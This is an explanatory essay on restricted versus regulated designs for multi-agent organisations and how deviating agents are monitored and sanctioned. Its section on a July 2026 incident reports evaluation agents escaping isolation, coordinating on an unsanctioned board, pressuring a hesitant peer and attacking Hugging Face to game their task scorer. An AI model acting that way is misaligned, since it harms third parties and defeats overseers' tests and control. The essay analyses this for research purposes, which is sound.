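# Restricted and regulated multi-agent organisations: may agents deviate from their roles, and who monitors and sanctions them?

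## What are restricted and regulated designs?

A multi-agent system is a set of programs, called agents, that act in a shared environment and choose their own actions based on what they believe and want. When the system as a whole has a job to do, its designer often writes an organisation for it, which specifies roles, the results that the agent in each role should bring about, and the rules that agent must follow while it takes part. Agents that fill these roles still make their own choices, so the designer has to decide what happens when an agent would rather not do what its role requires. In a restricted design, the designer assumes that every agent wants what its role requires and is able to achieve it. In a regulated design, agents may have desires of their own and may deviate from their roles, and somebody monitors them and sanctions them when they do.

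*Dimensions of Organizational Coordination* (Jensen, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2013), a short conference paper, draws this distinction using a fight between football fans as its running example. The example is simple enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

### The first responders

After a match between Feyenoord and Ajax, groups of fans are fighting and some of them are badly hurt. The medics at the scene are supposed to help the injured and the police officers are supposed to break up the fight, but the fans of one group will not let medics reach the injured of the other. A medic can assess whether somebody is injured and move that person to the ambulance, but cannot push a fan out of the way, as a police officer can.

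Every medic, officer and fan here is a program. Programs of this kind usually follow the beliefs-desires-intentions model. *On Programming Organization-Aware Agents* (Jensen, 2013) describes beliefs as concerning the environment and the other agents, desires as what the agent would like to achieve, and intentions as the desires it has committed to achieving. These are names for parts of a program's state. A medic that "does not want" to enter the fight is a program whose stored goals include staying out of it, and which uses those goals to choose its next move.

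The first responders' organisation has two roles, medic and police officer. A role is a position with objectives and norms attached, and it exists whether or not any agent fills it. Jensen and colleagues write their organisation in OperA, a modelling framework that keeps the aims of an organisation separate from the agents that act in it. Vázquez-Salceda, Dignum and Dignum (2005) describe roles more fully in *Organizing Multiagent Systems*, which presents OMNI, a framework they built partly on OperA. One of their examples is the member of a conference's programme committee. The role has an organisational objective, a state of affairs that the designer expects its holder to bring about. In this example, the objective is that a given paper has a review. Sub-objectives are the stages on the way: the member has read the paper, the member has written the report, and the organisers have received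 it. The role gives its holder the right to access the conference software. It also carries norms, which are obligations, prohibitions or permissions. A member who receives a paper must review it before the deadline, and one who finds that the author is a colleague must decline it as soon as possible.

The football scenario has objectives but no such list of norms. A medic must ensure that the injured are located and then that they are safe in the ambulance. Each of these is a "landmark", a description of a state that leaves open which actions lead to it. The landmarks are partially ordered. Somebody has to locate a fight before anybody can stop it, and the rescue objective becomes active only once the medics have located the injured. The specification also records who depends on whom. Medics depend on police officers to remove fans who block them, so a medic may hand that objective to an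 officer.

The more precisely a designer specifies a role's objectives, the less the agent in that role can decide for itself. Jensen and colleagues remark that surgery needs strict guidelines, yet the surgeon must be able to adapt when something unexpected happens. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the designer refines an objective until only one procedure satisfies it. The agent then becomes a traditional program with no freedom to react to changing circumstances. A designer can therefore remove much of an agent's autonomy through the wording of its role, before considering monitoring or sanctions.

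A designer needs to worry about unwilling agents mostly when other people build them. Jensen writes that in a fixed setting with a controlled number of agents, the designer can often implement the agents so that the states they desire coincide with those desirable for the whole system. In an open system, agents from different builders can enter and leave while it runs. *Programming Organization-Aware Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Hindriks and Jonker, 2009) gives internet marketplaces as a typical case. The designer does not write the newcomers' code and so cannot make their desired states match the system's needs. Jensen and colleagues compare an open system without any control to a hospital where anybody can walk in, go anywhere and take up the post of doctor or nurse, so that some sick people might still find treatment but nobody could count on it.

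A deviation is any departure from what a role requires, whether or not anyone notices it. It is also a violation if it breaks a norm. A medic that leaves an injured fan on the ground has deviated from the rescue objective; whether it has violated anything depends on whether the designer attached an obligation to rescue to the role. (The 2013 paper is looser about this, and has agents "violating their responsibilities".)

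### From the possibility of deviation to two designs

An agent that plays a role is expected to help achieve certain objectives and follow certain norms. Jensen and colleagues ask whether agents should be able to deviate from these expectations, and they work out what follows from each answer.

If agents may deviate from their roles, some kind of monitoring has to establish which agents have violated what, and appropriate sanctions have to follow. A monitor is whoever or whatever decides, from observations, that a violation has occurred. A sanction is a consequence for the violator, such as a fine, a loss of reputation or expulsion. The system also has to specify who is responsible for monitoring and sanctioning.

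If agents may not deviate, something has to force them to achieve their objectives. Jensen and colleagues think that this is probably impossible, and "certainly not ideal", without severe restrictions on the agents' autonomy. They do not argue the point at length, but the reason is that reaching an objective usually takes a series of well-chosen actions. Software around an agent can block forbidden actions, which the literature calls regimentation, but blocking actions does not get an injured fan into an ambulance. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues raise a similar objection to a proposal to fit each agent with an interface that stops every action its role does not allow. They object that the interface does not ensure the proactive behaviour that the role calls for. To force a rescue, the designer would have to pick each of the medic's actions, leaving the medic no choices to make.

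The designer can leave the agents' behaviour unrestricted but admit only agents that want to fulfil their organisational objectives and are capable of doing so. A medic, for example, must both want to help and be strong enough to carry people. Jensen and colleagues conclude that, with such agents, one can still expect the organisation's objectives to be met.

A restricted design does not prevent agents from deviating. Its designer assumes that they have no motive to. That assumption is hard to test, and if it is false of one agent, that agent can deviate in a system that may have no monitor to catch it. The designer of a regulated system needs to assume much less about what agents want, but has to build in ways to monitor and sanction them.

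A designer also need not treat all the agents in a system alike, as the argument does. In the 2013 terms, OMNI combines restricted institutional agents with regulated external agents. The institutional agents keep the organisation running as gatekeepers, notaries or monitors. The designer builds them and fully controls how they work, so Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues assume that they will agree with the objectives and follow the norms. External agents come from elsewhere and can't be assumed to do the same, so the institutional agents have to enforce the norms on them.

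OMNI provides a police role even for violations by the designer's own agents, as a continuous safety check in case one of them fails. This reason for monitoring doesn't depend on the agents' desires, since a medic that only wants to rescue the injured can still have a bug.

### Who reasons about the organisation

A specification has no effect until a program reads it and works out, moment by moment, which objectives fall to which agent and what to do about them. Jensen and colleagues call this organisational reasoning and divide it into two phases. The first, option consideration, identifies the currently active objectives that an agent is responsible for through its role. The second, organisational deliberation, determines whether the agent commits to one of these and whether it pursues the objective alone, with others or through others. For example, a medic whose way is blocked by a fan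 should consider delegating the fan's removal to a police officer. After removing the fan, the officer should be able to work out that the medic needs to be told. Two medics looking for injured people each benefit from knowing which rooms the other has checked.

The paper's second dimension is where this reasoning takes place, and one option is in the agents themselves. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues call an agent organisation-aware if it can reason about an organisation's specification and decide what to do on that basis. They distinguish levels of this ability. At the most basic level, an agent can understand a role and act it out. A more advanced agent can also consider whether to violate the role's requirements, weighing the benefit against possible sanctions, and an even more advanced one can reason about changing the specification. An organisation-aware agent needs only the first level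 in a restricted design, but the second becomes useful in a regulated one.

The other possibility is middleware, software that stands between the agents and the organisation. It allows agents from third parties to take part even if they don't understand the specification. The middleware keeps track of who holds which role and which objectives are active, and it passes tasks to the agents step by step. An intermediate option is a service that agents with some knowledge of the organisation can consult when they need to know more.

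Middleware has no access to the mental states of the agents it serves. For this reason, Jensen considers its organisational reasoning "superficial at best" and warns that it may put agents in undesirable situations that their own beliefs and desires would have led them to avoid. Hübner had argued in a set of lecture slides, *Organisational Programming* (2009), that an infrastructure can make agents respect the organisation whatever their internal architecture, whereas an approach that relies on the agents' own awareness does not suit every open system, since unknown agents may not behave well. Hübner's slide treats who does the reasoning and whether the agents are willing as one question, but an agent may understand an organisation perfectly and have no intention of serving it. Separating the two questions narrows the disagreement.

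The difference between middleware and organisation-aware agents is also a matter of degree. An agent that discloses nothing to the middleware gets only general, step-by-step guidance, while one that discloses all its beliefs and desires allows the middleware to reason much as an organisation-aware agent would. A population can also mix organisation-aware agents with agents that rely on middleware. Jensen and colleagues leave open the problems this raises, such as how the middleware would identify the agents that don't need its help. Although the boundaries are blurred, the two dimensions give four designs.

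| | Restricted: the designer assumes that agents desire their objectives and can achieve them | Regulated: agents may have desires of their own and may deviate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Middleware reasons about the organisation | Restricted-middleware. The middleware knows each agent's roles and objectives and hands out tasks step by step. The agents desire to carry out the tasks they receive. | Regulated-middleware. The middleware hands out tasks, or waits for agents to ask for its help. Agents may choose not to perform them. The middleware monitors the agents and sanctions violators. |
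| Agents reason about the organisation | Restricted-agent. Agents have beliefs about the organisation and use them to decide which objectives to pursue, which to delegate and how to coordinate. | Regulated-agent. Agents understand their obligations and may violate them at the risk of a sanction. Monitoring and sanctioning fall to the agents themselves. |

### A medic that will not enter the fight

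Jensen and colleagues simulate the scenario in Blocks World for Teams, an environment in which agents carry coloured blocks from rooms to a drop zone. The blocks represent injured fans and the drop zone represents the ambulance. A room holds only one agent, so a hostile fan can keep a medic out by entering first. One medic has a personal desire to avoid rescuing a particular person, who lies in the middle of the fight. Jensen and colleagues use this medic to compare middleware with organisation-aware agents. They do not apply the example to the regulated designs, but their definitions determine most of what would happen there.

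In the restricted-middleware design, the middleware assigns the rescue. It can split the objective of rescuing everyone into one sub-objective per injured person and give each to the nearest medic. If the nearest medic is the reluctant one, it may well get the task anyway, because the middleware has little or no access to its desires. The design has no procedure for refusal, since the medic is assumed to desire whatever tasks the middleware sends. If the medic still stays outside, the middleware might detect that the injured fan has not reached the ambulance, since it needs some way of perceiving completed objectives to do all the coordinating. But nobody is responsible for treating this as a violation, and no sanction follows.

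In the restricted-agent design, the medic assigns the rescue to itself. The paper's medics follow rules written in GOAL, a language for programming agents in terms of their beliefs and goals. Roughly, one rule makes the agent record an objective as an option if the objective is active and the agent holds a role responsible for it. Another rule turns an option into a goal. To let the medic refuse, a programmer only has to add a condition to the second rule, for instance that the person to be rescued is not in the middle of the fight. It is better for the medic to get the fight moved. In Jensen's slides for a doctoral symposium, a medic that wants to be in a blocked room asks a police officer to remove the fan. But Jensen and colleagues concede that the objective may never be met if the fight never stops and the medic keeps refusing. Medics tell each other about their progress, so the others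 might infer this from the lack of news, but they have no way to sanction the medic.

This second medic seems out of place in a restricted design, where every agent supposedly desires the organisation's objectives, but "desires its objectives" can mean more than one thing. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues classify agents by how they rank a role's objectives against their own goals. An agent that enacts its role socially keeps its own goals but gives priority to the role's, while a selfish agent puts its own goals first. In the extreme cases, an agent ignores its own goals for as long as it holds the role, or ignores the role. A medic that wants every fan rescued, but wants even more to stay out of the fight, does desire its organisational objective, yet it leaves the fan on the ground. Jensen and colleagues write that the assumption of desire gives assurance that the objectives will eventually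 be achieved. The assumption can give that assurance only if "desire" means that the role's objectives take priority whenever they conflict with something else the agent wants.

In the regulated-middleware design, the middleware may again assign the rescue, or it may wait until the medic asks for a task. Either way, the medic can decline. The middleware now has to detect violations and respond to them, and someone has to specify in advance what counts as a violation. OMNI has a format for this. Its entry for a committee member who fails to review a paper gives a condition (the member had the paper, has not reviewed it, and the deadline has passed), a sanction (removal from the committee), the roles whose holders must detect the violation, and actions to repair the damage (finding a new reviewer and assigning them the paper). An entry for the medic would be similar. If the medic had the task,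 the time is up and the fan is not in the ambulance, the medic loses its role and another medic gets the task.

Two things can go wrong even if the middleware does all this. First, it detects only behaviour, so an entry this crude would also catch a medic that was willing to go in but could not because no police officer had cleared the way. Second, the agents in this design are not aware of the organisation. *A Framework for Organization-Aware Agents* (Jensen, Dignum and Villadsen, 2017) notes that agents that do not understand the organisational model may not understand the sanctions either, in which case the sanctions may have no effect. Expelling a medic that does not understand the sanctions would still keep it from taking the place of a better one, but would not deter it.

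In the regulated-agent design, the medic reads its own role, sees that it is responsible for the rescue and knows it may be sanctioned if it does nothing, then decides for itself whether to act. Jensen's slides describe the crudest way of deciding as a fixed order, in which a selfish agent puts its desires before its obligations and a social agent does the reverse. The slides recommend comparing consequences instead, as an employee might decide to work because not working leads to dismissal. A medic that reasons this way enters the fight or accepts the penalty, whichever it expects to be less bad.

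The other agents have to notice the refusal, which is awkward in this simulation because only an agent inside a room can see who is lying there. A colleague who suspects the medic would have to go and look. On how agents should respond, Jensen and colleagues say only that monitoring and sanctioning is "distributed among the agents in the system". Whoever builds the system has to decide whether a police officer may sanction a medic, what the sanction would be, and what happens if no agent acts.

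### The ordering by complexity, and what the paper built

Jensen and colleagues rank the four designs by complexity. They consider a design simpler if middleware does the organisational reasoning instead of the agents, and simpler if the system is restricted rather than regulated. Restricted-middleware is therefore the simplest design and regulated-agent the most complex. This leaves restricted-agent and regulated-middleware unranked relative to each other, since each is simpler than the other in one respect.

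They do not define or measure complexity, and they give almost no argument for the ranking. Complexity here is most naturally read as the amount of programming required. Middleware keeps the organisational reasoning in one place, whereas organisation-aware agents each need their own. A regulated system also needs monitors and sanctions, and its agents need some way of weighing sanctions if they are to respond to them sensibly. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues support this last step, saying that agents that know when breaking a norm is to their advantage are "quite more complex" because they have to reason about the possible consequences of every action. It is less clear whether the ranking would hold under a fuller count of the work and resources each design requires.

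The 2013 paper is conceptual. It sets out four designs but considers only the two restricted ones. Its GOAL rules show an agent reasoning about its organisation. According to the paper, a programmer could use the same building blocks to write middleware as a GOAL agent that reasons on behalf of the others. The paper reports no measurements. It does not count the fans rescued, compare middleware with organisation-aware agents, or include a run in which an unwilling medic is sanctioned. The rules do show that a programmer can equip a GOAL agent that knows nothing of organisations to use a specification. This is a modest and useful result about programming, but it is not evidence for or against regulated designs.

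Jensen and colleagues leave to future research how to get the same assurance when agents can't be assumed to want the objectives. Two of them later returned to the question. Jensen, Dignum and Villadsen present AORTA, a framework that adds organisational reasoning to an existing agent as a component. The 2017 version includes obligations with conditions and deadlines, so an agent can deliberately violate one and face a sanction. (They now contrast "regulated" systems, which leave violations possible, with "regimented" ones, which block the action, rather than with "restricted" ones.) They write that it may be possible to guarantee that a sanction follows a violation, but not that the sanction repairs the damage or changes how the agent behaves. For example, the designer could guarantee that the reluctant medic will lose its post, but not that anyone will fetch the fan.

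## Can a designer count on agents wanting what the organisation wants?

The assumption behind restricted designs is almost thirty years older than the football scenario. Distributed artificial intelligence, the field that first studied groups of programs solving problems together, began with systems that a single designer had planned as a whole. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) observed that virtually everyone in the field assumed the programs' goals were identical, or at least free of conflict. Each program would share its data and hypotheses with the others and carry out any task they requested. They called this the benevolent agent assumption and dropped it. On a Hebrew University page about early research there, Rosenschein recalls coining "benevolent agents" for the components of earlier systems, which were assumed to share a common interest, while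 widening the field to include self-interested agents.

### What benevolence is worth

Rosenschein and Genesereth objected that agents in the real world have their own desires and will not necessarily help each other. Their examples were autonomous vehicles from two allied armies that meet with different goals, and automated secretaries that arrange a meeting while each represents its owner's wishes. The agents' interests conflict only partly in such cases, and even enemy vehicles might both gain by avoiding combat for a while. Research that assumed agents were benevolent generally could not handle agents like these.

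They use a payoff table to introduce their notation. It also shows what benevolence can be worth, although they do not use it to make that point. Two agents each choose A or B at the same time. The first number in each cell is the row agent's payoff and the second is the column agent's.

| | Column agent chooses A | Column agent chooses B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row agent chooses A | 3 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
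| Row agent chooses B | 2 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The row agent does better with A whatever the column agent does (3 rather than 2 if the column agent chooses A, and 2 rather than 0 if it chooses B). The column agent can work this out, and its best reply to A is B, so each gets 2. If the row agent chose B and the column agent chose A, the row agent would still get 2, but the column agent would get 5. Two benevolent agents would settle on this outcome, since it helps the column agent a great deal and leaves the row agent no worse off. A self-interested row agent has no reason to choose B, and the column agent would be unwise to count on it, because a row agent that expects A can get 3 by choosing A as well.

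Rosenschein and Genesereth's remedy is to let the agents make promises. Each agent names the set of joint outcomes it would accept. If all the sets share an outcome, that outcome is the deal, and the agents must do their part. If they share several, a fair arbiter picks one. This helps when both sides gain from a deal. In the table it may not help, since the row agent gets 2 with or without a deal. One of the paper's theorems implies that the row agent can rationally leave out an outcome that gains it nothing, if the column agent's offers do not depend on the row agent's.

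Promises in this model are binding, so the paper assumes that something makes agents keep their promises instead of making an assumption about what they want. Whoever builds a real system has to ensure this, either by sanctioning agents that break promises or by making promises impossible to break.

### When one party builds every agent

A designer who builds every agent has good reasons to assume benevolence. In the football scenario, a line of code adds an objective to the medics' goals, and a builder who can write this line for every agent does not have to persuade any of them. If the builder discovers a way of acting that is good for the system, they can add it to all the agents in the next version. A designer without this power has to make acting that way in the interest of selfish agents.

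If the agents want what the organisation wants, the designer can also believe what they report. Suppose that middleware uses the positions medics report to assign each injured fan to the nearest medic. A benevolent medic reports its true position, but one that would rather stay out of the fight has a reason to claim to be further away. The designer then has to check positions or give the medics an incentive to report honestly.

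Agents that share a goal can still get in each other's way. Rosenschein and Genesereth give the example of robots building a space station. All of them want the station built, but fuel runs low, objects drift, and robots with different tasks come into conflict over things nobody could fully predict. Two medics can have the same problem at the door of a room that holds only one agent. They need a rule about who goes first or a way to negotiate, but not sanctions. This kind of conflict therefore does not undermine the restricted design, though the designer still has to plan for it.

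Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, treats autonomy as relational, in that an agent is autonomous from somebody with respect to something. The paper distinguishes executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. Roughly, a medic with executive autonomy decides how to reach an injured fan, while a medic with motivational autonomy also decides whether to make the rescue its goal. It adopts that goal only if doing so serves a goal it already has. Others can influence such an agent by giving it reasons, but they cannot directly install a goal in it.

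In these terms, a restricted design can leave agents all their executive autonomy, but it must either leave out motivational autonomy or rely on agents to use it in the organisation's favour. Leaving it out seems harmless when the designer writes the medics, since a medic program doesn't need its own reasons for rescuing people. In an open system the designer can't leave it out, because the agents arrive with goals that somebody else gave them. The designer can only try to select agents whose goals suit the organisation.

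### Selecting agents at entry

In 2003, Dastani, Dignum and Dignum set out to define when an agent can enact a role. They were interested in agents that take up a role temporarily, such as a personal assistant program that becomes a buyer in an online auction. In a 2017 paper on organisation-aware agents, Jensen and colleagues summarise two tests from this line of work. Here, O is the set of the role's objectives and G is the set of the agent's goals.

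- The role is compatible with the agent if O is a subset of G and the agent's plans can achieve the objectives in O.
- The role and the agent are consistent if no goal in G conflicts with an objective in O.

Compatibility is close to what the restricted design assumes, since it requires both the desire and the means to fulfil the role. An agent can be consistent with a role but not compatible with it, or the reverse. A program that only wants to buy a train ticket is consistent with the role of medic, but has no motive to rescue anybody. The reluctant medic of the football scenario is compatible with its role if it wants every fan rescued and has a plan for doing it. It is not consistent with the role, because it also wants to stay out of the fight, and one of the fans is lying in the middle of it.

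A designer can't easily establish in advance that an agent's goals are consistent with its role's objectives, because whether they conflict can depend on the circumstances. For example, the goal of staying out of fights does not conflict with the objective of rescuing people until somebody is injured in a fight. A designer could require that an agent's goals could never conflict with the role's objectives, but few agents with goals of their own would meet this requirement.

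If an agent's own goals conflict with its role's objectives, what it does depends on which it ranks higher. Jensen and colleagues take from the same line of work the distinction between social enactment, which puts the role's objectives first, and selfish enactment, which puts the agent's own goals first. A selfish medic and a social one can have the same goals and plans, so both get the same result on compatibility and consistency. They also behave identically until a conflict arises. A designer who wants only social agents therefore has to find out about a ranking that may not affect an agent's behaviour until then.

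In Jensen and colleagues' summary, the agent itself applies the tests to decide whether a role suits it. This works well for the agent, which has no reason to deceive itself, but it protects the organisation only from agents that would rather not hold a role they do not fit. A role can bring access to resources or power over other agents, and an agent that wants these may apply whether or not it cares about the objectives. If the designer asks such an agent for its test results, it can claim to be compatible, consistent and social.

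OperA, the framework behind the football organisation, has a gatekeeper role, held by an agent that the designer programs. In an extended version of OperA, a role can list the capabilities it requires, such as being able to perform certain actions, perceive certain things and send certain messages. When an agent applies for a role, the gatekeeper asks about each required capability. In the basic version of this check, it admits the applicant if the applicant claims to have them all. For example, an agent that cannot recognise colours would not get a role that involves searching for coloured blocks, but the gatekeeper might suggest one that involves only carrying them.

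As Jensen and colleagues note, the gatekeeper relies on what the agent tells it. It therefore admits an agent that overstates its abilities. More importantly for the restricted design, it asks only what the applicant can do, so an honest medic could answer yes to every question without intending to rescue anyone.

The designer could make the gatekeeper less trusting by having it ask for a certificate from a third party that has examined the agent, give the agent a trial run, look up its reputation, or demand its code and verify it. A trial run is good evidence of ability, because an agent that cannot carry a fan will fail to carry one during the trial. It is much weaker evidence of desire, because an agent that wants the post has reason to behave well until it gets it. A reputation covers more situations, but a newcomer has none. Inspecting the code gives the best evidence of what an agent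 wants, at least when its goals are written in a readable form, but builders may refuse to hand over the code and verification is complicated.

All these checks apply to the agent at the moment it enters the organisation. But agents like those programmed by Jensen and colleagues routinely adopt and drop goals. A medic that drops the rescue goal stops being compatible with its role, and one that acquires a new goal may stop being consistent with it. Social enactment is more robust to such changes, because a social medic can acquire any number of new goals without harming the organisation, as long as it still ranks the role's objectives above them.

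Even that ranking should perhaps not be permanent. Jensen and colleagues remark that obligations toward a trusted agent should become less important if that agent becomes less trustworthy. A medic that never revised its priorities would keep obeying a colleague that had started giving it bad instructions. So a designer has some reason to want agents whose priorities can change, but such an agent cannot guarantee on entry what it will want later. The designer has to keep checking after entry to learn of a change, which already moves the design towards a regulated one.

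### Wanting, being able and understanding

An agent may not want to achieve its objective, may be unable to, or may misunderstand what the objective is. Any one of these problems can occur without the other two.

A medic can want to rescue a fan and know that this is its job, but fail to reach the fan because others block the way and it isn't strong enough to move them. It may also lack an opportunity rather than a skill. The same medic could carry the fan easily if the doorway were clear, so a gatekeeper that tested whether it could carry people would have found nothing wrong.

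The reluctant medic has the strength and knows its job, and would simply rather not go in.

Suppose a medic wants injured people to be safe and can carry them, but its builder uses "safe" to mean "away from the fighting", while the organisation means "in the ambulance". The medic carries each fan round the corner, puts them down and considers the objective achieved. According to Jensen and colleagues' 2017 paper, to avoid this an agent has to share the organisation's vocabulary for the domain, know what roles and objectives are, and be able to turn the specification into decisions about what to do. This medic fails only the first requirement.

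An observer who sees only that a fan is not in the ambulance cannot tell the three medics apart, even though they need different remedies. The first needs a police officer, the second might change its mind if sanctioned, and the third needs a translation. A sanction would not help the first or the third. Castelfranchi similarly argues that nobody can change another agent's beliefs by promises or threats. Fining the third medic may make it want to do better, but the fine alone will not teach it what "safe" means.

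### Agents that receive their roles by prompt

In many current systems the agents are built on large language models, which choose each step by generating text. The designer usually assigns roles in the prompt, for instance by telling one agent that it is the programmer and another that it is the tester, and the same model may fill both roles. It is much easier to give these agents a specification they can use, because it can be in ordinary English, but no easier to find out what they want. A builder of the football medics can point to the line of code where an objective becomes a goal. A prompt also contains the objective, but whether the agent will give it priority depends on how the model was trained, often by another company.

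*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) lists an agent ignoring its role specification among fourteen ways in which multi-agent LLM systems fail. Expert annotators identified these failures in an early version of the study by examining five open-source frameworks across 150 tasks, according to the summary in *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The study later grew to 1,642 annotated records of runs from seven frameworks, according to *ToMAS* (2026). *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as the first large-scale empirical study of failures in such systems.

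Such a record can show that a tester started writing the program itself, but it is much harder to tell from the record whether the tester misread its role, could not do the testing, or gave priority to something else. Cemri and colleagues' categories suggest that misunderstanding is often part of the problem. Their taxonomy lists unclear roles, ambiguous specifications and missing constraints as faults of system design. It lists conflicting objectives separately, with breakdowns in communication, as misalignment between agents. *ToMAS* attributes most of the failures in the taxonomy to defects in specification and coordination rather than to weaknesses of the underlying models.

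Clearer roles help, but they do not solve the whole problem. *ToMAS* reports that written role specifications and standard operating procedures reduce the failures that come from a system's design. Misalignment between agents persists, and agents that exchange messages successfully often still fail to combine what each of them knows. The early version of Cemri and colleagues' study also found that refining the role definitions and the orchestration was not enough. Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), warn that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed.

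This is good evidence that a designer needs more than willing agents, but weak evidence about whether the agents were willing, because the taxonomy classifies what went wrong in a run and does not measure what an agent would do if its role conflicted with something it wanted more. The runs date from 2025 or earlier, and current models are much more capable, so the mix of failures may have changed.

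Language-model agents can also be too accommodating. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites research on debates between agents, in which pressure to agree could suppress correct minority views. An agent that gives up a correct answer because its peers disagree might give up its objective in the same way. OpenAI saw something similar on a large scale in the summer of 2026.

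### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating several of its models on cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into test software by using a particular weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some of them found a way to communicate, and a group of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two accounts appeared on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation.

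OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of these took part in the attack. The other 500 or so used the board without joining the attack, and most of the agents never used it.

The others cannot all be counted as agents that stayed loyal to their tasks. Most of them may never have come across the board. By the afternoon of July 11, when the attack was under way, the vast majority of the agents then using the board were taking part in it, so many of the 500 may have been active at other times. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out, but the totals do not show how many others did the same.

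The two accounts differ somewhat on motive. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the tasks, rather than by stealing answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on answers, calling the agents' attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing grade on the tasks OpenAI had given them. Neither Wijk and colleagues nor OpenAI attributes the attack to a grudge against Hugging Face or to a project of the agents' own.

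This makes the incident an awkward case for the benevolence assumption. In one sense the agents strongly wanted what they were supposed to want, but the objective was to break into the test software in the intended way, and many of them pursued a pass instead. The two goals lead to much the same behaviour when an agent can solve its task, but many of these tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and that 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An agent with an impossible task could not achieve the objective, but it might still get a pass by cheating.

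The restricted design also depends on agents being able to achieve their objectives. Many of the agents that deviated could not, and wanting to so strongly made things worse. OpenAI lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the patterns that contributed to the incident, and says that the agents rarely gave up. A designer who selects the agents that most want an objective may be selecting those that will break the most rules when they cannot achieve it.

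Wijk and colleagues describe agents that recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and joined it anyway, so a failure to understand the limits of the task does not explain the behaviour either. OpenAI quotes an agent that paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

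OpenAI also reports that agents adopted goals from one another, and that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to pursue whatever might be useful to the group. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to produce information for the others. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents' runs, 9 had at some point received work traceable to it. In role-enactment terms, some of these agents behaved socially, since they put a group's objectives ahead of their own tasks, but OpenAI had not set up that group. An entry check before the evaluation could not have found these goals, because the agents picked them up from each other while running.

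Wijk and colleagues inferred the agents' motives from their recorded reasoning and actions, and their evidence has limits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many and too long to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A small fraction of the activity was missing from their data. OpenAI could also redact their report, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

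The incident refutes the general claim that agents will keep to their assigned objectives as long as a single party builds them all, since OpenAI had trained these models and set up the runs. The case for benevolence under one builder assumes the builder can write the agents' goals, but OpenAI had to instil them through training, which can reward the wrong thing. OpenAI found that attempts at complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to try similar things in the evaluation.

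We cannot estimate from this incident how often language-model agents abandon their roles. The agents ran with reduced safeguards, and most of the trouble came from one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The 700 agents also read each other's messages, so a few early decisions could have drawn in the rest, and we cannot treat them as 700 independent trials. OpenAI had given the agents separate tasks, some of them impossible, rather than organising them as a team. Their behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how a medic and a police officer would behave with achievable objectives and a legitimate way to ask each other for help.

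OpenAI responded by accelerating its alignment training, which is meant to produce models that want the right things. It also introduced stricter isolation and put considerably more computing power into monitoring its agents' thinking while they work.

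## When is it useful to let an agent deviate?

An agent can do harm by keeping to its role, not only by departing from its task as OpenAI's agents did. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot guide dog whose owner tells it to go forward because the pedestrian light is green. The dog detects a car running the red light and moves the other way, which violates the norm that it must obey its owner but leaves the owner better off.

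### The argument for permitted deviation

The argument starts from the premise that designers cannot foresee every circumstance. Slavkovik and colleagues hold that people can write constraints to fit every situation only in a small, controlled environment. The guide dog's designer could add an exception for cars that run red lights, but would then need others for cyclists, open manholes and broken signals, and the list has no obvious end. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, make a similar point about the people who write norms, who have limited powers of reasoning and have to decide under uncertainty. They add that agents also have limited powers of reasoning and make mistakes, which is one reason policy makers often prefer to make violations impossible. The premise therefore shows that the rules will sometimes be wrong,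 but not that the agent will be right on those occasions.

The second premise is that the agent on the spot may know more. The dog has detected a car that its owner doesn't know about and its designer could not have known about. But the agent's extra knowledge is mostly about what is near it. A medic that leaves the ambulance to help a fan on the other side of the street can see the fan, but may not know that two colleagues are already on their way.

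The third premise is that following the role can then defeat its purpose. The dog's role is to get its owner around safely, and walking into traffic would defeat that. To act on this premise, an agent has to know what its role is for. A dog that knows only that it must obey cannot tell a dangerous command from an inconvenient one.

Together the premises support a fairly narrow permission to deviate, for agents that have relevant local knowledge, understand the purpose of the role and act to serve it. Slavkovik and colleagues also describe a driverless taxi that breaks a 50 km/h limit to arrive sooner. The road is dry and empty, so speeding may not endanger anyone, and the taxi can fairly claim to know something the people who set the limit did not. But keeping to the limit would not make the road less safe. It would only delay the taxi, and the argument does not justify deviating to save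 time.

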